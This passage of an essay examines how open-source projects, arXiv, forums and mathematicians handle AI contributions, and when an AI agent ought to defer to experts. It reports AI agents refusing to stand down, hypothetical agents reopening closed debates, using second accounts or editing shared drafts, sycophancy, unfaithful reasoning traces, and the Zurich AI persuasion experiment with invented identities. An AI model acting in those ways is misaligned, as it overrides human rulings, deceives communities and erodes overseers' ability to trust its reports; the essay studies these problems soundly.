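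A correct report also takes longer to deal with than a false one. A maintainer can close a report once she sees that the function it describes doesn't exist. If the function exists and misbehaves, she has to work out whether an attacker could exploit it. Some of the faults depend on combinations of settings that nobody is likely to use. curl's maintainers still can't dismiss a genuine vulnerability for being minor, because somebody else could get it listed in CVE, the international catalogue of security flaws, through its appeals process.

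A stream of mostly accurate reports led curl to ask people, from 26 October, to report flaws of low or medium severity in public. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) hoped this would spread the work among more people, though each report would still take as much work. He accepted that attackers would have slightly longer to exploit the flaws before users received a fix.

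In November curl had a chance to measure what a single AI contributor costs. A maintainer had signed the project up for Anthropic's OSS-Scanner, a service that looks for security flaws in important free software, and it emailed curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts:

| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Real vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
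| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The change proposed in the wrong finding would have introduced the flaw it described. But 41 of the 45 findings identified real problems, a very good record by the standards of most forums. The scanner was much worse at judging importance. Only five findings needed to be handled as vulnerabilities, partly because curl had recently raised its threshold for what counts as one.

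Stenberg filed the findings over several days to avoid overloading his team, and eleven of the bugs were still unfixed when he wrote about them on 18 November. He valued the fixes but thought curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed so trivial. By 5 December, another 25 had arrived, and the team postponed them all until after its next release.

The scanner had to report the minor findings, because Stenberg thought that other people with similar tools, possibly including attackers, would probably have found them anyway. But it could have described each one in a few lines and classed more of them as ordinary bugs, as it did with 23 other findings in the same report.

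### Researchers who write more papers

arXiv is a free online archive where researchers post papers, usually before peer review. Volunteer moderators check that each one belongs there. In October 2025, *Attention Authors* (2025) announced that computer scientists could submit review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them. This relieved arXiv's moderators by leaving the checking to other volunteers. Those volunteers are also short of time.

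*Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 submissions led to almost 9,000 requests for help from staff and moderators. 闻乐 (2026), writing for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, adds that submissions in the artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold in two years, while those in the other categories roughly doubled. arXiv also complained of "salami" papers, which split one piece of research into several papers.

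On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month. Rejected papers count towards the limit because moderators have to read them too. arXiv also kept its 2024 limit of three submissions under way at any time. Boboris called the new limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools and works out how many papers authors using AI can reasonably submit.

Total submissions can't show how much of the growth comes from AI, since more people may also be doing research. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues followed individual researchers in *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (*Science*, 2025). When researchers' abstracts began to show signs of AI use, their output rose by about a third on arXiv, and by more than half on the archives bioRxiv and SSRN, relative to researchers whose abstracts showed no such signs. Researchers who were probably not native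 English speakers gained the most. Some people may have turned to AI because they already had more to write up, so AI may not have caused the whole increase.

Kusumegi and colleagues also found that the quality of a paper's writing had become a poor guide to the quality of its research. Papers with more complex prose were more likely to end up in a journal or at a conference if they showed no signs of AI use, but less likely if they did. A moderator with 40,000 submissions could once use the prose as a quick, rough indication of quality, but now she has more papers to judge and has to read further into each one.

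### What each remedy makes costly

A cap gives contributors a reason to be selective, because a slot used on a weak paper can't be used on a good one. arXiv's monthly limit works this way, but it counts only the person who submits a paper, and telescoper (2026), an astronomy blogger, expects large research groups to get round it by taking turns. An operator with forty agents could get round a forum's cap by giving each agent its own account. A cap on agents therefore has to cover all of an operator's agents together, so the community needs to know who operates each one.

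curl has a different kind of cap. In October it cut the number of open pull requests, or proposed code changes, that one contributor may have at a time to two, whether or not they use AI. A contributor gets a slot back when the maintainers have dealt with an earlier change, so the limit automatically adjusts to how fast they can work. Under arXiv's monthly limit, slots come back on the first of the month even if the moderators are still behind.

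LessWrong used to have a guideline that authors spend at least a minute of work per 50 words. A 600-word post would take at least 12 minutes, long enough to read it almost five times. But nobody could see whether an author had spent the time. The rule also only makes sense for people, because an agent gives up nothing by waiting 12 minutes before posting. This is one reason to require a human co-author.

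Gwern Branwen, a writer and longtime LessWrong member, instead proposed a rule about results in *LLM Acceptable-Use Policy*. Under this rule, a person must improve AI-written text before posting it, unless the point is to show what the AI wrote. That includes checking that the references exist and support the text, fixing mistakes, and making sure that a model's edits are improvements. Gwern also held that writing a comment should never take much less effort than reading it, and saw no value in pasting in a chatbot's answer, since readers can ask a chatbot themselves.

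This argument worked well against the chatbots of 2024. It is weaker against an agent that has spent a night simulating a network protocol, because a reader can't get the same result by asking a chatbot one question. The agent may have added something valuable before any person worked on the text, and readers need a short report and a way to check it.

In August 2026, five teams from the project behind the Rust programming language adopted a policy for its main code repository, as Nelson (2026) announced in *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy*. The Rust Project's *LLM Usage Policy* requires anyone who wants to submit code that a model created to first find a reviewer who agrees to look at it. The code must be well tested, the author and reviewer must both commit to understanding it fully, and outsiders may submit only changes that are very unlikely to undermine Rust's safety guarantees.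 The reviewer can turn down the work before spending hours on it, which curl's maintainers can't safely do with a security report.

The Rust Project also limits the overall share of merged changes that models create. If that share exceeds half in any six-week period, the project stops merging such changes for at least ten days and until the share falls below half. The limit protects the code more than it protects reviewers, because reviewers may spend just as long on changes they reject. It is also meant to stop AI from becoming a requirement for taking part.

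The Rust Project is stricter than Gwern about written comments. People may not post a comment as their own if a model originally created it, however much they have edited it. They may quote a model's text if they mark it clearly and their own words make sense without it. The Project concedes in its policy that many of the clauses are unenforceable, but it aims to make people choose between following the rules and knowingly breaking them. A critic in the forum discussion *Rust-lang/rust LLM policy* sympathised with the overworked reviewers but objected to the policy's "presumption of inferiority" about work done with a model's help.

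Some communities set stricter requirements for newcomers because nobody yet knows how carefully they check their work. LessWrong's original policy barred first-time writers from submitting any AI-written text, but let established members use it under certain conditions. This rule protects moderators from newcomers' AI-written text, but not from an established member who starts posting ten times as much.

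The following table applies these rules to the agent with forty 600-word posts, although arXiv, curl and Rust wrote theirs for papers and code.

| Rule | What the agent would need to post all forty |
|---|---|
| arXiv: two submissions a month | 20 months |
| curl: two open at a time | Readers who have finished with the first 38 |
| LessWrong's former guideline: a minute per 50 words | Eight hours of a person's time |
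| Gwern: a person must improve the text | A person able to improve every post |
| Rust Project: agreement beforehand | A willing reviewer for every post |

The LessWrong guideline would still let one determined person flood a forum, since eight hours of editing could take up 333 hours of other people's reading time. The Rust Project's rule and curl's limit do more to prevent this because they depend on how much readers can manage.

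### The good work that limits stop

Caps also restrict people who have done nothing wrong. Avasthi (2026), a biologist, criticised arXiv's limit in a piece that Claude organised from a set of complaints and she then revised. She gave the examples of a laboratory with three papers ready after two years of work and a student who wants to post several thesis chapters. Because a rejection uses up a slot, authors may withhold unusual work that a moderator might turn down. arXiv attributes much of the strain to a fairly small share of authors, and Avasthi argued that it should restrict those authors instead of everyone.

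Moderators have to read papers to find out who is abusing the system, and they have little time to do so. For most authors, arXiv's limit only delays a paper. The laboratory can post its third paper the following month, though that helps little if a conference deadline falls first.

curl gives a better idea of what a stricter limit might lose. By 21 November it had merged code from more than 200 people in 2026, a record, according to Stenberg (2026), in *Daniel's week*, of 21 November. Five newcomers had made at least ten accepted changes each. Stenberg (2026), in *Daniel's week*, of 5 December, credited AI with giving many new contributors the help and confidence they needed. He had to spend more of his own time reviewing their work, but he thought a larger team was worth it. A ban on AI-assisted code would probably have kept some of these people away, whereas curl's cap lets them continue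 once the maintainers have dealt with their first changes.

### AI help for readers

Avasthi wants arXiv to use AI to handle the flood of papers that AI helped cause. Software could check whether a paper's statistics follow from its data, and papers with their data and code attached could move through the queue faster. She thinks honest researchers could supply this material easily, while people inventing papers in bulk would find it hard to fake.

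Some projects already use AI to review contributions but leave decisions to people. At curl, AI systems comment on proposed changes, and a maintainer still approves each change. In the Rust Project, a maintainer must approve any review bot before it posts, and the bot needs a clearly labelled account. Its objections hold up a change only if a human reviewer endorses them. Without this last condition, authors could spend a lot of time answering bot comments that no reviewer had read.

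AI triage is most promising where a computer can test the claim. Stenberg says AI-written reports often include a good program for triggering the flaw. curl could run that program automatically before anyone reads the report, and close the report if the program doesn't trigger the flaw. Software could also group duplicate reports, which have become common because several people run the same tools on the same code.

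Judging importance is harder. OSS-Scanner presented 45 findings as vulnerabilities and the maintainers accepted five, so a triage system with the same weakness might have let the other 40 through. Authors and reviewers at AAAI-26 also complained that AI reviews judged importance badly. When a triage system only changes the order in which people read, a mistake delays a good contribution, but if the system rejects contributions by itself, a working group might never see the one message warning that its protocol will fail.

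## When should an AI defer to human experts, and they to it?

An AI agent that thinks a community has made a mistake has to decide whether to keep acting on its view and whether to keep holding it. It should nearly always show procedural deference, which means accepting the ruling of a chair or moderator even when the agent is right about the facts. How much epistemic deference it should show, by changing its mind, depends on who disagrees with it, how often each side has been right before, and whether anyone can check the claim directly.

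### Right about the protocol, wrong to keep posting

The agent that simulated the IETF's draft protocol saw it collapse under heavy traffic. Suppose the agent objects to the draft, and the working group discusses the objection for two weeks. Several engineers reply that their networks will never carry that much traffic, and the chair declares rough consensus and closes the topic. Suppose also that the agent is right and the protocol will fail within five years. The agent could reopen the topic every week, post under a second name, or use its access to the shared draft to insert a fix.

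The agent should do none of these things. The chair can see that the agent is certain but not that it is right, and an agent with a faulty simulation could be just as certain. If confident agents may override rulings, so may every agent instructed, as MJ Rathbun was, not to stand down when it is right. The group would then have no way to end an argument, even when the agent is wrong.

In addition to the disputed fact, the ruling covers the group's decision to accept a risk rather than delay another year. The agent may know more than anyone else about the probability of a collapse, but the people who will run the networks have a better claim to decide how much risk to accept.

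Deferring can do harm, since users will suffer if the protocol fails. But the agent may still appeal, or its operator may publish the simulation elsewhere for anyone to rerun. If the chair had closed the topic before anyone answered the objection, there would have been no rough consensus in Resnick's sense, and the appeal should succeed. The agent also doesn't have to pretend to agree. It can write that it still expects a collapse but will stop posting about it. TomWikiAssist did part of this when it called its block fair. Some bodies, such as ISO and IEC, ask for more and don't let an AI stand in for a participant at all.

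A dispute among mathematicians raised a similar question after OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts on 6 October 2026, many of them solving open problems. The Association for Human Mathematics complained in its *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) that an advisory group of mathematicians had told AI companies not to test advanced problems on internal models. It also said that OpenAI claimed to derive its legitimacy from this group. Aaronson (2026) replied in *The Mathocalypse* that the association's members speak only for themselves.

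Even if the proofs are all correct, they don't answer the complaint, which was about who should decide how companies use such models. But OpenAI had no procedure to defer to. Mathematics has no chair who can close a topic, and OpenAI published the papers in its own repository, not in a journal that had rejected them. If OpenAI did rely on the advisory group for its legitimacy, it owed the group an explanation for ignoring its advice, though this duty is weaker than a working-group member's duty to follow a chair's ruling.

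### How much should a disagreement change your mind?

John Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) argued that people can rationally believe something because an expert has good reasons for it, even if they don't know those reasons and couldn't follow them. Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's example was a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment alone. His *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991) argued that this dependence requires experts to be honest, competent and careful, and to recognise the limits of their own knowledge. A language model may be highly competent and still fail to recognise those limits.

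Hardwig was mostly concerned with people who know less than the expert. David Christensen's *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007) considers people who are equally good at the task. In his example, you and some friends split a restaurant bill, and you work out in your head that each person owes $43. A friend who is just as reliable at arithmetic gets $45. Christensen argues that you should become much less sure of your answer and consider the two figures about equally likely to be right, because yours isn't more likely to be right just because it's yours. If your friend had said $450, which is more than the whole bill, you could reasonably assume that he had made a mistake.

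Adam Elga's *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007) gives a general rule. Before hearing the other person's answer, you estimate how likely you are to be right if the two of you disagree. If you do disagree, that estimate should be your confidence in your answer. Between equals it is one half, but the rule also works when one side has a better record.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an engineer has been right on 90% of yes-or-no questions about congestion and an agent on 80%, and that their mistakes are independent. They disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong. The engineer is right and the agent wrong in 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% of cases, and the reverse happens in 0.1 × 0.8 = 8%. The engineer is therefore right in 18 of every 26 disagreements, or 69%. When they disagree, the agent should lower its confidence in its own answer from 80% to 31%, and the engineer should also lower theirs,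 from 90% to 69%.

In *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* (2010), Thomas Kelly objects that this sort of rule gives too little weight to the evidence behind the opinions. Two people who have both misread a proof don't arrive at a reasonable view by averaging their errors. Kelly holds that if one person reasoned well from the evidence and the other badly, the first may stay closer to her original view, though she should still give the disagreement some weight. This is hard to apply because both people usually think they are the one who reasoned well.

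How much an expert community should rely on track records depends heavily on how much time it has. A chair who must decide tonight can do little better than follow Elga and look at those records. A group with a month can rerun the simulation and find out who reasoned well, so the records matter much less.

An AI's record is also harder to use than a person's. An agent might be right 95% of the time about whether a simulated protocol collapses, but only 60% of the time about how network operators will configure it, so a single overall score would be misleading. And because an agent's operator can replace the underlying model overnight, its record, unlike an engineer's, may come from a different model.

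Readers also can't always question an AI about its reasons. A colleague can ask an engineer a year later why she chose a setting, but an agent's session may be long over by then, and a new session could only reconstruct a plausible explanation from whatever notes survive. Even an explanation given at the time may leave out what mattered. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic slipped hints to the answers into test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about 25% of the time. An agent should therefore post its code, settings and logs, which people can examine without its help. Readers have good reason to give less weight to a conclusion posted without these records.

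### AI systems give way too easily

MJ Rathbun would not back down, but language models are more often sycophantic, meaning they tend to agree with a user whether or not the user is right. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) traced this partly to training on human ratings, which rewards agreement because raters tend to prefer answers that match their own views.

*SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg et al., 2025) tested three chatbots by disputing their answers to questions about mathematics and medicine. The chatbots changed their answers in 58% of cases. They went from wrong to right in about 44% of all cases and from right to wrong in about 15%. Rebuttals that cited a source were the most likely to make a chatbot abandon a correct answer. Expert communities want participants to accept good corrections, so the 44% figure is not bad in itself. But if an agent also accepts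 bad corrections, other participants learn little from its change of mind.

*BrokenMath* (2025), by Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, tested models on competition problems whose statements were altered to be false but plausible. When asked to prove these statements, GPT-5, the best model tested, went along with them 29% of the time. Models have improved a great deal since then, so current rates may be much lower.

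Models also conform to groups. In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025), Weng, Chen and Wang put a model into a discussion with other agents that all gave the same wrong answer. In some versions, the other agents had first answered earlier questions correctly. Every model tested conformed to some extent, and the size of the majority affected how much. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), by Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, found that debate between models could make their answers less accurate, even when the stronger models outnumbered the weaker ones. Models often abandoned a correct answer to agree with the others.

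An agent that defers too readily on a standards list could bury a true warning. Suppose it warns of a possible collapse, and a senior engineer replies that nobody has ever seen such a collapse in practice. The agent thanks him for the clarification, and the chair records the objection as resolved. An agent that withdraws a claim should say which new fact or which flaw in its reasoning changed its mind. The engineer's experience is evidence that the agent should take into account, but repeating the same point more firmly adds no new evidence.

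### People trust AI advice too much

Experts can be just as quick to defer to an AI. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
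|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the misleading cases right.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had taken a course on using AI. Those who saw ChatGPT advice with deliberate errors in half of the cases scored about 73% on diagnosis, while those who saw advice without errors scored 85%. So training in the use of AI did not fully protect the doctors from being misled by its errors.

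Doctors in these experiments worked alone and made quick decisions, while a mailing list has many readers and weeks to think. But each reader may assume that somebody else has checked the agent's figures. A reviewer can partly protect herself by writing down her own view before she reads the agent's. If she reads the agent's view first and then asks a sycophantic model whether she has understood the problem, she and the model may agree without either having checked anything.

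### Can an AI originate an idea?

Farrell and Feng's IETF draft gives a reason to keep humans in charge, in a section that Feng wrote alone. Feng argues that AI systems "cannot originate", because they only recombine and extend what they were trained on, and that better models will not change this. Feng concludes that humans should originate and AI should execute.

Mathematics is a good test of this claim, because a model can't copy a solution to an unsolved problem. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős made a conjecture about how many pairs of points on a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture, which most mathematicians had believed, in May 2026. The model found a counterexample using algebraic number theory, a distant field that nobody had successfully applied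 to the problem. Within days, people had used related techniques to solve other important problems. Tim Gowers, a leading mathematician, wrote that if a human had written the paper, he would have recommended it to one of the field's top journals without hesitation.

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released separate AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a 1979 conjecture about two formulas for a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026) explains that both formulas involve picking one number from each row without using a column twice, multiplying the numbers, and adding up the results for every possible way of picking. In the determinant, some of the results count as negative, which makes it quick to compute. The proofs show that the permanent has no comparable shortcut using additions and multiplications. Both come with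 versions written for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof.

Anthropic's 70-page paper lists Claude as its only author, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026). In more than forty years, nobody had proved that computing the permanent of a table with m rows takes more than roughly m² log m steps. Tom Gur, a researcher at Cambridge, said the advance went far beyond mathematicians' earlier techniques (quoted in 张, *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, 2026).

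Roman Sauer's reaction to OpenAI's October release partly supports Feng. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician wrote that two of the solutions relied on his own trick of replacing one kind of geometric object with another. This is recombination, as Feng says, but Sauer also called the solutions "deeply creative" because the two problems were almost unrelated. He added that mathematicians, too, are said to have only a few tricks, which they apply repeatedly. If we consider people original when they recombine old ideas in unexpected places, we should apply the same standard to models.

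The proofs refute the claim that AI systems can't produce new ideas, but they don't settle Feng's narrower point that a model can't recognise when people are asking the wrong question. The model was working on problems that had already been posed. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that Leslie Valiant posed the VP ≠ VNP problem and that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 existing problems to work on.

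Feng's working rule is that a person should form the position before the AI writes it up. The rule needs a different justification, and a good one is that whoever signs a message should be able to defend it. That reason would hold even if the AI had better ideas.

### Checking the proof instead of trusting its author

Readers of an ordinary mathematical paper rely partly on the author's reputation and partly on the referees. A proof checker such as Lean makes both much less important. The author writes the theorem and every step of the proof in a formal language. A small program, the kernel, accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from the axioms, definitions and earlier theorems. The kernel applies the same rules whether the author is a famous professor or a language model.

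People still have to make sure that the formal theorem means what they intend. According to Lean's official manual, the check is meaningful only if it does. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. A careless version in Lean might allow any "natural number", which in Lean includes zero. The statement is then false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would accept it as well-formed, although nobody could prove it.

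It is easy to miss that a valid proof proves the wrong theorem. Of the 290 results in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, according to Xena. OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper solves a problem from 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. Anyone who saw only the words "checked in Lean" would have wrongly believed that the main theorem had been checked.

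Readers can guard against this by writing the statement themselves. Comparator, a tool listed in Lean's package catalogue, Reservoir, takes one file with the theorem the reader wants proved and another with someone's claimed proof. According to its instructions, copied on Ecosyste.ms, a successful run guarantees that both files contain the same statement, that the proof uses only the axioms the reader permitted, and that the kernel accepts it. This guarantee holds only if the kernel is sound and the reader controls the first file.

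Usually a reader then has to examine about a page of definitions instead of a long proof. But some theorems take much longer to state. The classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom has had checked in Lean, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Running the check can also take a lot of computing power. When Anthropic asked the writer of the Xena post to look at 13 million lines of code proving Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend him a machine with 96 processor cores.

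Lean code made a difference in the October release. Leech and colleagues counted three proofs withdrawn and 14 repaired by 10 October, and Xena notes that the three withdrawn papers, which shared a sign error, had no Lean code. But Cohn (2026) argued in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that mathematics aims at understanding, not just answers. A community may accept that a theorem is true because Lean's kernel has checked the proof, and still ask someone to explain why it is true.

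People can trust the agent's network simulation for a similar but weaker reason. Anyone can rerun the code to check the agent's claim that the protocol collapsed. But an engineer still has to judge whether the simulated network resembles a real one, just as a mathematician has to judge whether the formal statement is the right theorem.

### How the Erdős problems site handles AI

Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, started erdosproblems.com in 2023 to track the questions Erdős left behind. It now lists more than 1,200. In August 2025 Bloom added comments, and professionals and hobbyists began working on problems together there. Wouter van Doorn, who works in customer service support, posted an argument on the site that November. Terence Tao, one of the world's best-known mathematicians, said he had found a flaw in it. They settled the matter by arguing back and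 forth until Tao agreed that van Doorn was right.

The site's members also check AI-written proofs in public. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted an AI's proof for problem 333, which the site listed as unsolved. He and his friend Liam Price believed it was the first time an AI had solved one of the site's open problems alone. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had resolved the problem himself in 1977. Barreto admitted the mistake and asked everyone to search the literature more carefully. Lean couldn't have caught this error, because it checks whether a proof is valid, not whether it is new.

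In January 2026 the pair used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 728, and this time nobody found an earlier proof. Barreto had an AI tool called Aristotle verify the logic, and another member posted a write-up by ChatGPT. Price says he doesn't know enough mathematics to verify such solutions himself, but with Barreto's help he has found mathematicians willing to check them. Both men later published a paper with Tao and others. So the site's members accept AI ideas from someone who can't verify them alone, as long as a competent person or a proof checker does.

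Bloom objects to work that nobody has read. He told Quanta Magazine that people were posting papers of 100 to 200 pages in which an AI had generated the proof, checked it and written it up. He accepts AI as a programming tool, and had ChatGPT write the code for the website and its comments. But in a December 2025 discussion archived by the Lean community (2025), he said he didn't want to add any "AI based enhancements" to the site.

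To measure AI systems, Bloom relies on formal proof. He chose 68 open problems for their interest and difficulty for *FrontierMath Erdős*, a benchmark he published with Tom Adamczewski. A problem counts as solved only if the AI proves or disproves it in Lean, so no human referee has to read hundreds of attempts. The best of five models solved 3% within a budget of $300 per problem. OpenAI's October release then solved many of the 68 at once, according to Epoch AI's page for the benchmark.

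MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for research mathematicians, is much stricter. Its moderators will probably delete a post if they judge its mathematics to be AI-generated, according to the help page *What is this site’s policy on content generated by generative artificial intelligence*. Other mathematicians have built a separate venue, MathHelm (2026), for discussing AI-generated papers.

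Letting AI in has had a downside on the Erdős site too. Noga Alon of Princeton, who has solved dozens of Erdős's problems, has stopped trying to solve more because he sees no point now that AI can. Van Doorn concedes that current models are better at mathematics than he is, but he still enjoys simplifying and generalizing their proofs. He says his final versions are easier for other people to read.

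### Questions that no proof can settle

Most questions that expert communities argue about can't be settled by checking a proof. A standards group, for example, may need to know whether operators will adopt a protocol, but its members can only make a judgment and wait. The best evidence about whose judgment to trust comes from forecasting contests, which score predictions once the outcome is known.

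Metaculus, a forecasting site, regularly compares bots with a team of ten professional forecasters on mostly short-term questions, such as one in spring 2026 about how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question in the latest round. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

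The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* came to a similar conclusion in July 2026 on a different set of questions. Superforecasters are people with exceptional records in forecasting contests. Good Judgment, a company that sells their forecasts and so has a commercial reason to disagree, said in *Not So Fast* that AI models had not equalled its forecasters in work for clients, though it acknowledged that its sample was small.

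On short-term questions of this kind, neither side now has good grounds to expect the other to give way, and under Elga's rule they would meet near the middle. It is less clear how far these records apply to a standards group, whose questions may take ten years to resolve and whose answers often nobody scores. An engineer who has watched operators ignore three earlier protocols knows something that a record on Tesla deliveries doesn't reflect. The agent should give her view considerable weight, and she should tell it about the three protocols.

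### Why fifty agents are not fifty witnesses

Adding more bots did not help in the Metaculus contest. A team of all 274 bots scored 12.08 points per question below the professionals, far worse than the ten best bots. Wilson's result doesn't show why, but the weaker bots may have lowered the average. Even when agents are equally good, though, combining them helps little if they tend to make the same mistakes.

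Suppose n agents each estimate the traffic load at which the protocol will fail, and their errors all have the same variance, σ². If the errors are independent, the average of the estimates has a variance of σ²/n, so fifty agents are much more accurate than one. If any two agents' errors have a correlation of r, the variance of the average is σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. To find how many independent agents would do equally well, set this equal to σ²/m and solve for m:

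m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With 50 agents and r = 0.6, this gives 50/30.4, or about 1.6. The table gives the effective number of voices for other cases.

| Correlation between errors | 5 agents | 50 agents | 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 50 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 8.5 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

However many agents join, their effective number cannot exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation between them. If r is 0.6, an operator who adds 950 agents to the first 50 gives the group almost no new information.

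Nobody knows the right value of r for agents on a mailing list, and it will vary with the question. It is probably high for copies of one model with the same instructions, and using models from different companies may not lower it much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. That is a good reason not to treat the models as independent, though it is not the same as a correlation of 0.6. More accurate models tended to share more of their errors, even when the models came from different companies.

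The formula applies to people too. A hundred engineers from one company, trained on the same equipment, do not provide a hundred independent opinions. But a community usually has some idea of who works where, while it may not know that fifty accounts run on one model. This gives it another reason to ask which model an agent uses and who operates it.

Fifty agents can still be useful if they look for different things. One might test the protocol on satellite links while another reads the archive for earlier failures, and each could find a flaw the others missed. The formula gives less weight to the agents' agreement, but it doesn't discount any new flaws they find. A chair who receives fifty messages predicting a collapse can check, as she would with messages from people, whether any of them contains a reason that the first did not.

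## Should an AI try to persuade?

An AI agent should be free to persuade an expert community with good reasons, because members persuade one another that way. It should never pretend to be somebody else or invent supporters. Giving people a long series of factual claims falls between these extremes. Experiments on the public show that AI systems can change people's minds this way, and that some of the claims are false.

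### Four ways to win over a working group

Suppose the agent that simulated the IETF's draft protocol ran it 100 times and it collapsed in 60. If the agent posts all 100 results with its code and says the draft needs a fix, it is giving reasons. An engineer who disagrees can examine the 40 runs where the protocol didn't collapse and argue that real networks are more like those.

If the agent posts only the 60 failures, it is choosing its evidence to win the argument. Everything it posts may be true, but readers might have reached a different conclusion if they had seen the full record.

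The agent could also tailor its message to readers' traits. After learning from the archive that the chair used to work on satellite links, it might write to her about satellites, and it might tell a thrifty colleague how much a late fix would cost. Or it could pose as a network operator whose customers had lost service, or fake agreement by using five other accounts to report the same collapse.

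Communities already forbid people to mislead others about who they are. Wikipedia bans sock puppets, and Reddit bans misleading impersonation. Communities are more relaxed about selective evidence and about tailoring arguments to an audience. A scientist who leaves unwelcome results out of a paper may be guilty of misconduct, but people on mailing lists routinely make only their best points and expect their opponents to supply the others. LessWrong, however, encourages members to write to inform rather than to persuade. Tailoring is often good manners, as when an engineer explains a problem in terms her reader knows, though Wikipedia forbids recruiting only sympathetic editors to a discussion.

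Tolerating selective evidence assumes that everyone works at roughly the same speed. When an engineer presents only her best evidence, her colleagues can look for the rest about as fast as she can write. An agent can produce selected evidence much faster than people can check it. It can also read the posting history of all 200 people on a mailing list before writing to each of them.

### The secret experiment on r/changemyview

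On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million members, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply makes the poster reconsider, the poster awards it a "delta". From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written replies there to find out how many deltas the replies would receive.

The team randomly assigned each post to one of three conditions, according to its extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). In the generic condition, language models saw only the post. In the personalised condition, another model first read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. The third condition used a model trained on past comments that had won deltas. For each post, the system wrote 16 replies, a model picked the best in a knockout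 tournament, and an account posted it after a delay, typically about 15 minutes. A researcher read every comment before it was posted to make sure it was not harmful or unethical.

| Source of the reply | Share of replies that won a delta |
|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18.0% |
| AI, generic | 16.8% |
| AI, trained on winning comments | 9.0% |
| Human members | 2.7% |

The personalised replies did better than 99% of the forum's regular commenters and 98% of those who had earned at least 30 deltas. According to the abstract, nobody on the forum suggested that an AI might have written the comments.

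Some of the accounts used invented identities. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) lists a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The team's instructions for its profiling model, published in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, also stated that the users had given informed consent and agreed to donate their data, although they had done neither.

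The researchers told the forum's moderators about the study after collecting the data. They apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it. The moderators complained to the university and asked it to block publication, then told the forum's members on 26 April 2025. According to The Decoder, they objected particularly to the personalisation, which they said the team had added without a further ethics review.

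The university first said that the project had produced important insights at minimal risk, so suppressing it would be disproportionate. It gave the lead researcher a formal warning. A few days later it told 404 Media that its ethics committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the team to justify the approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules fully. The advice was not binding. The university promised stricter reviews, including coordination with the communities involved. Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands, and the researchers decided not to publish.

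### The breach of consent and the result

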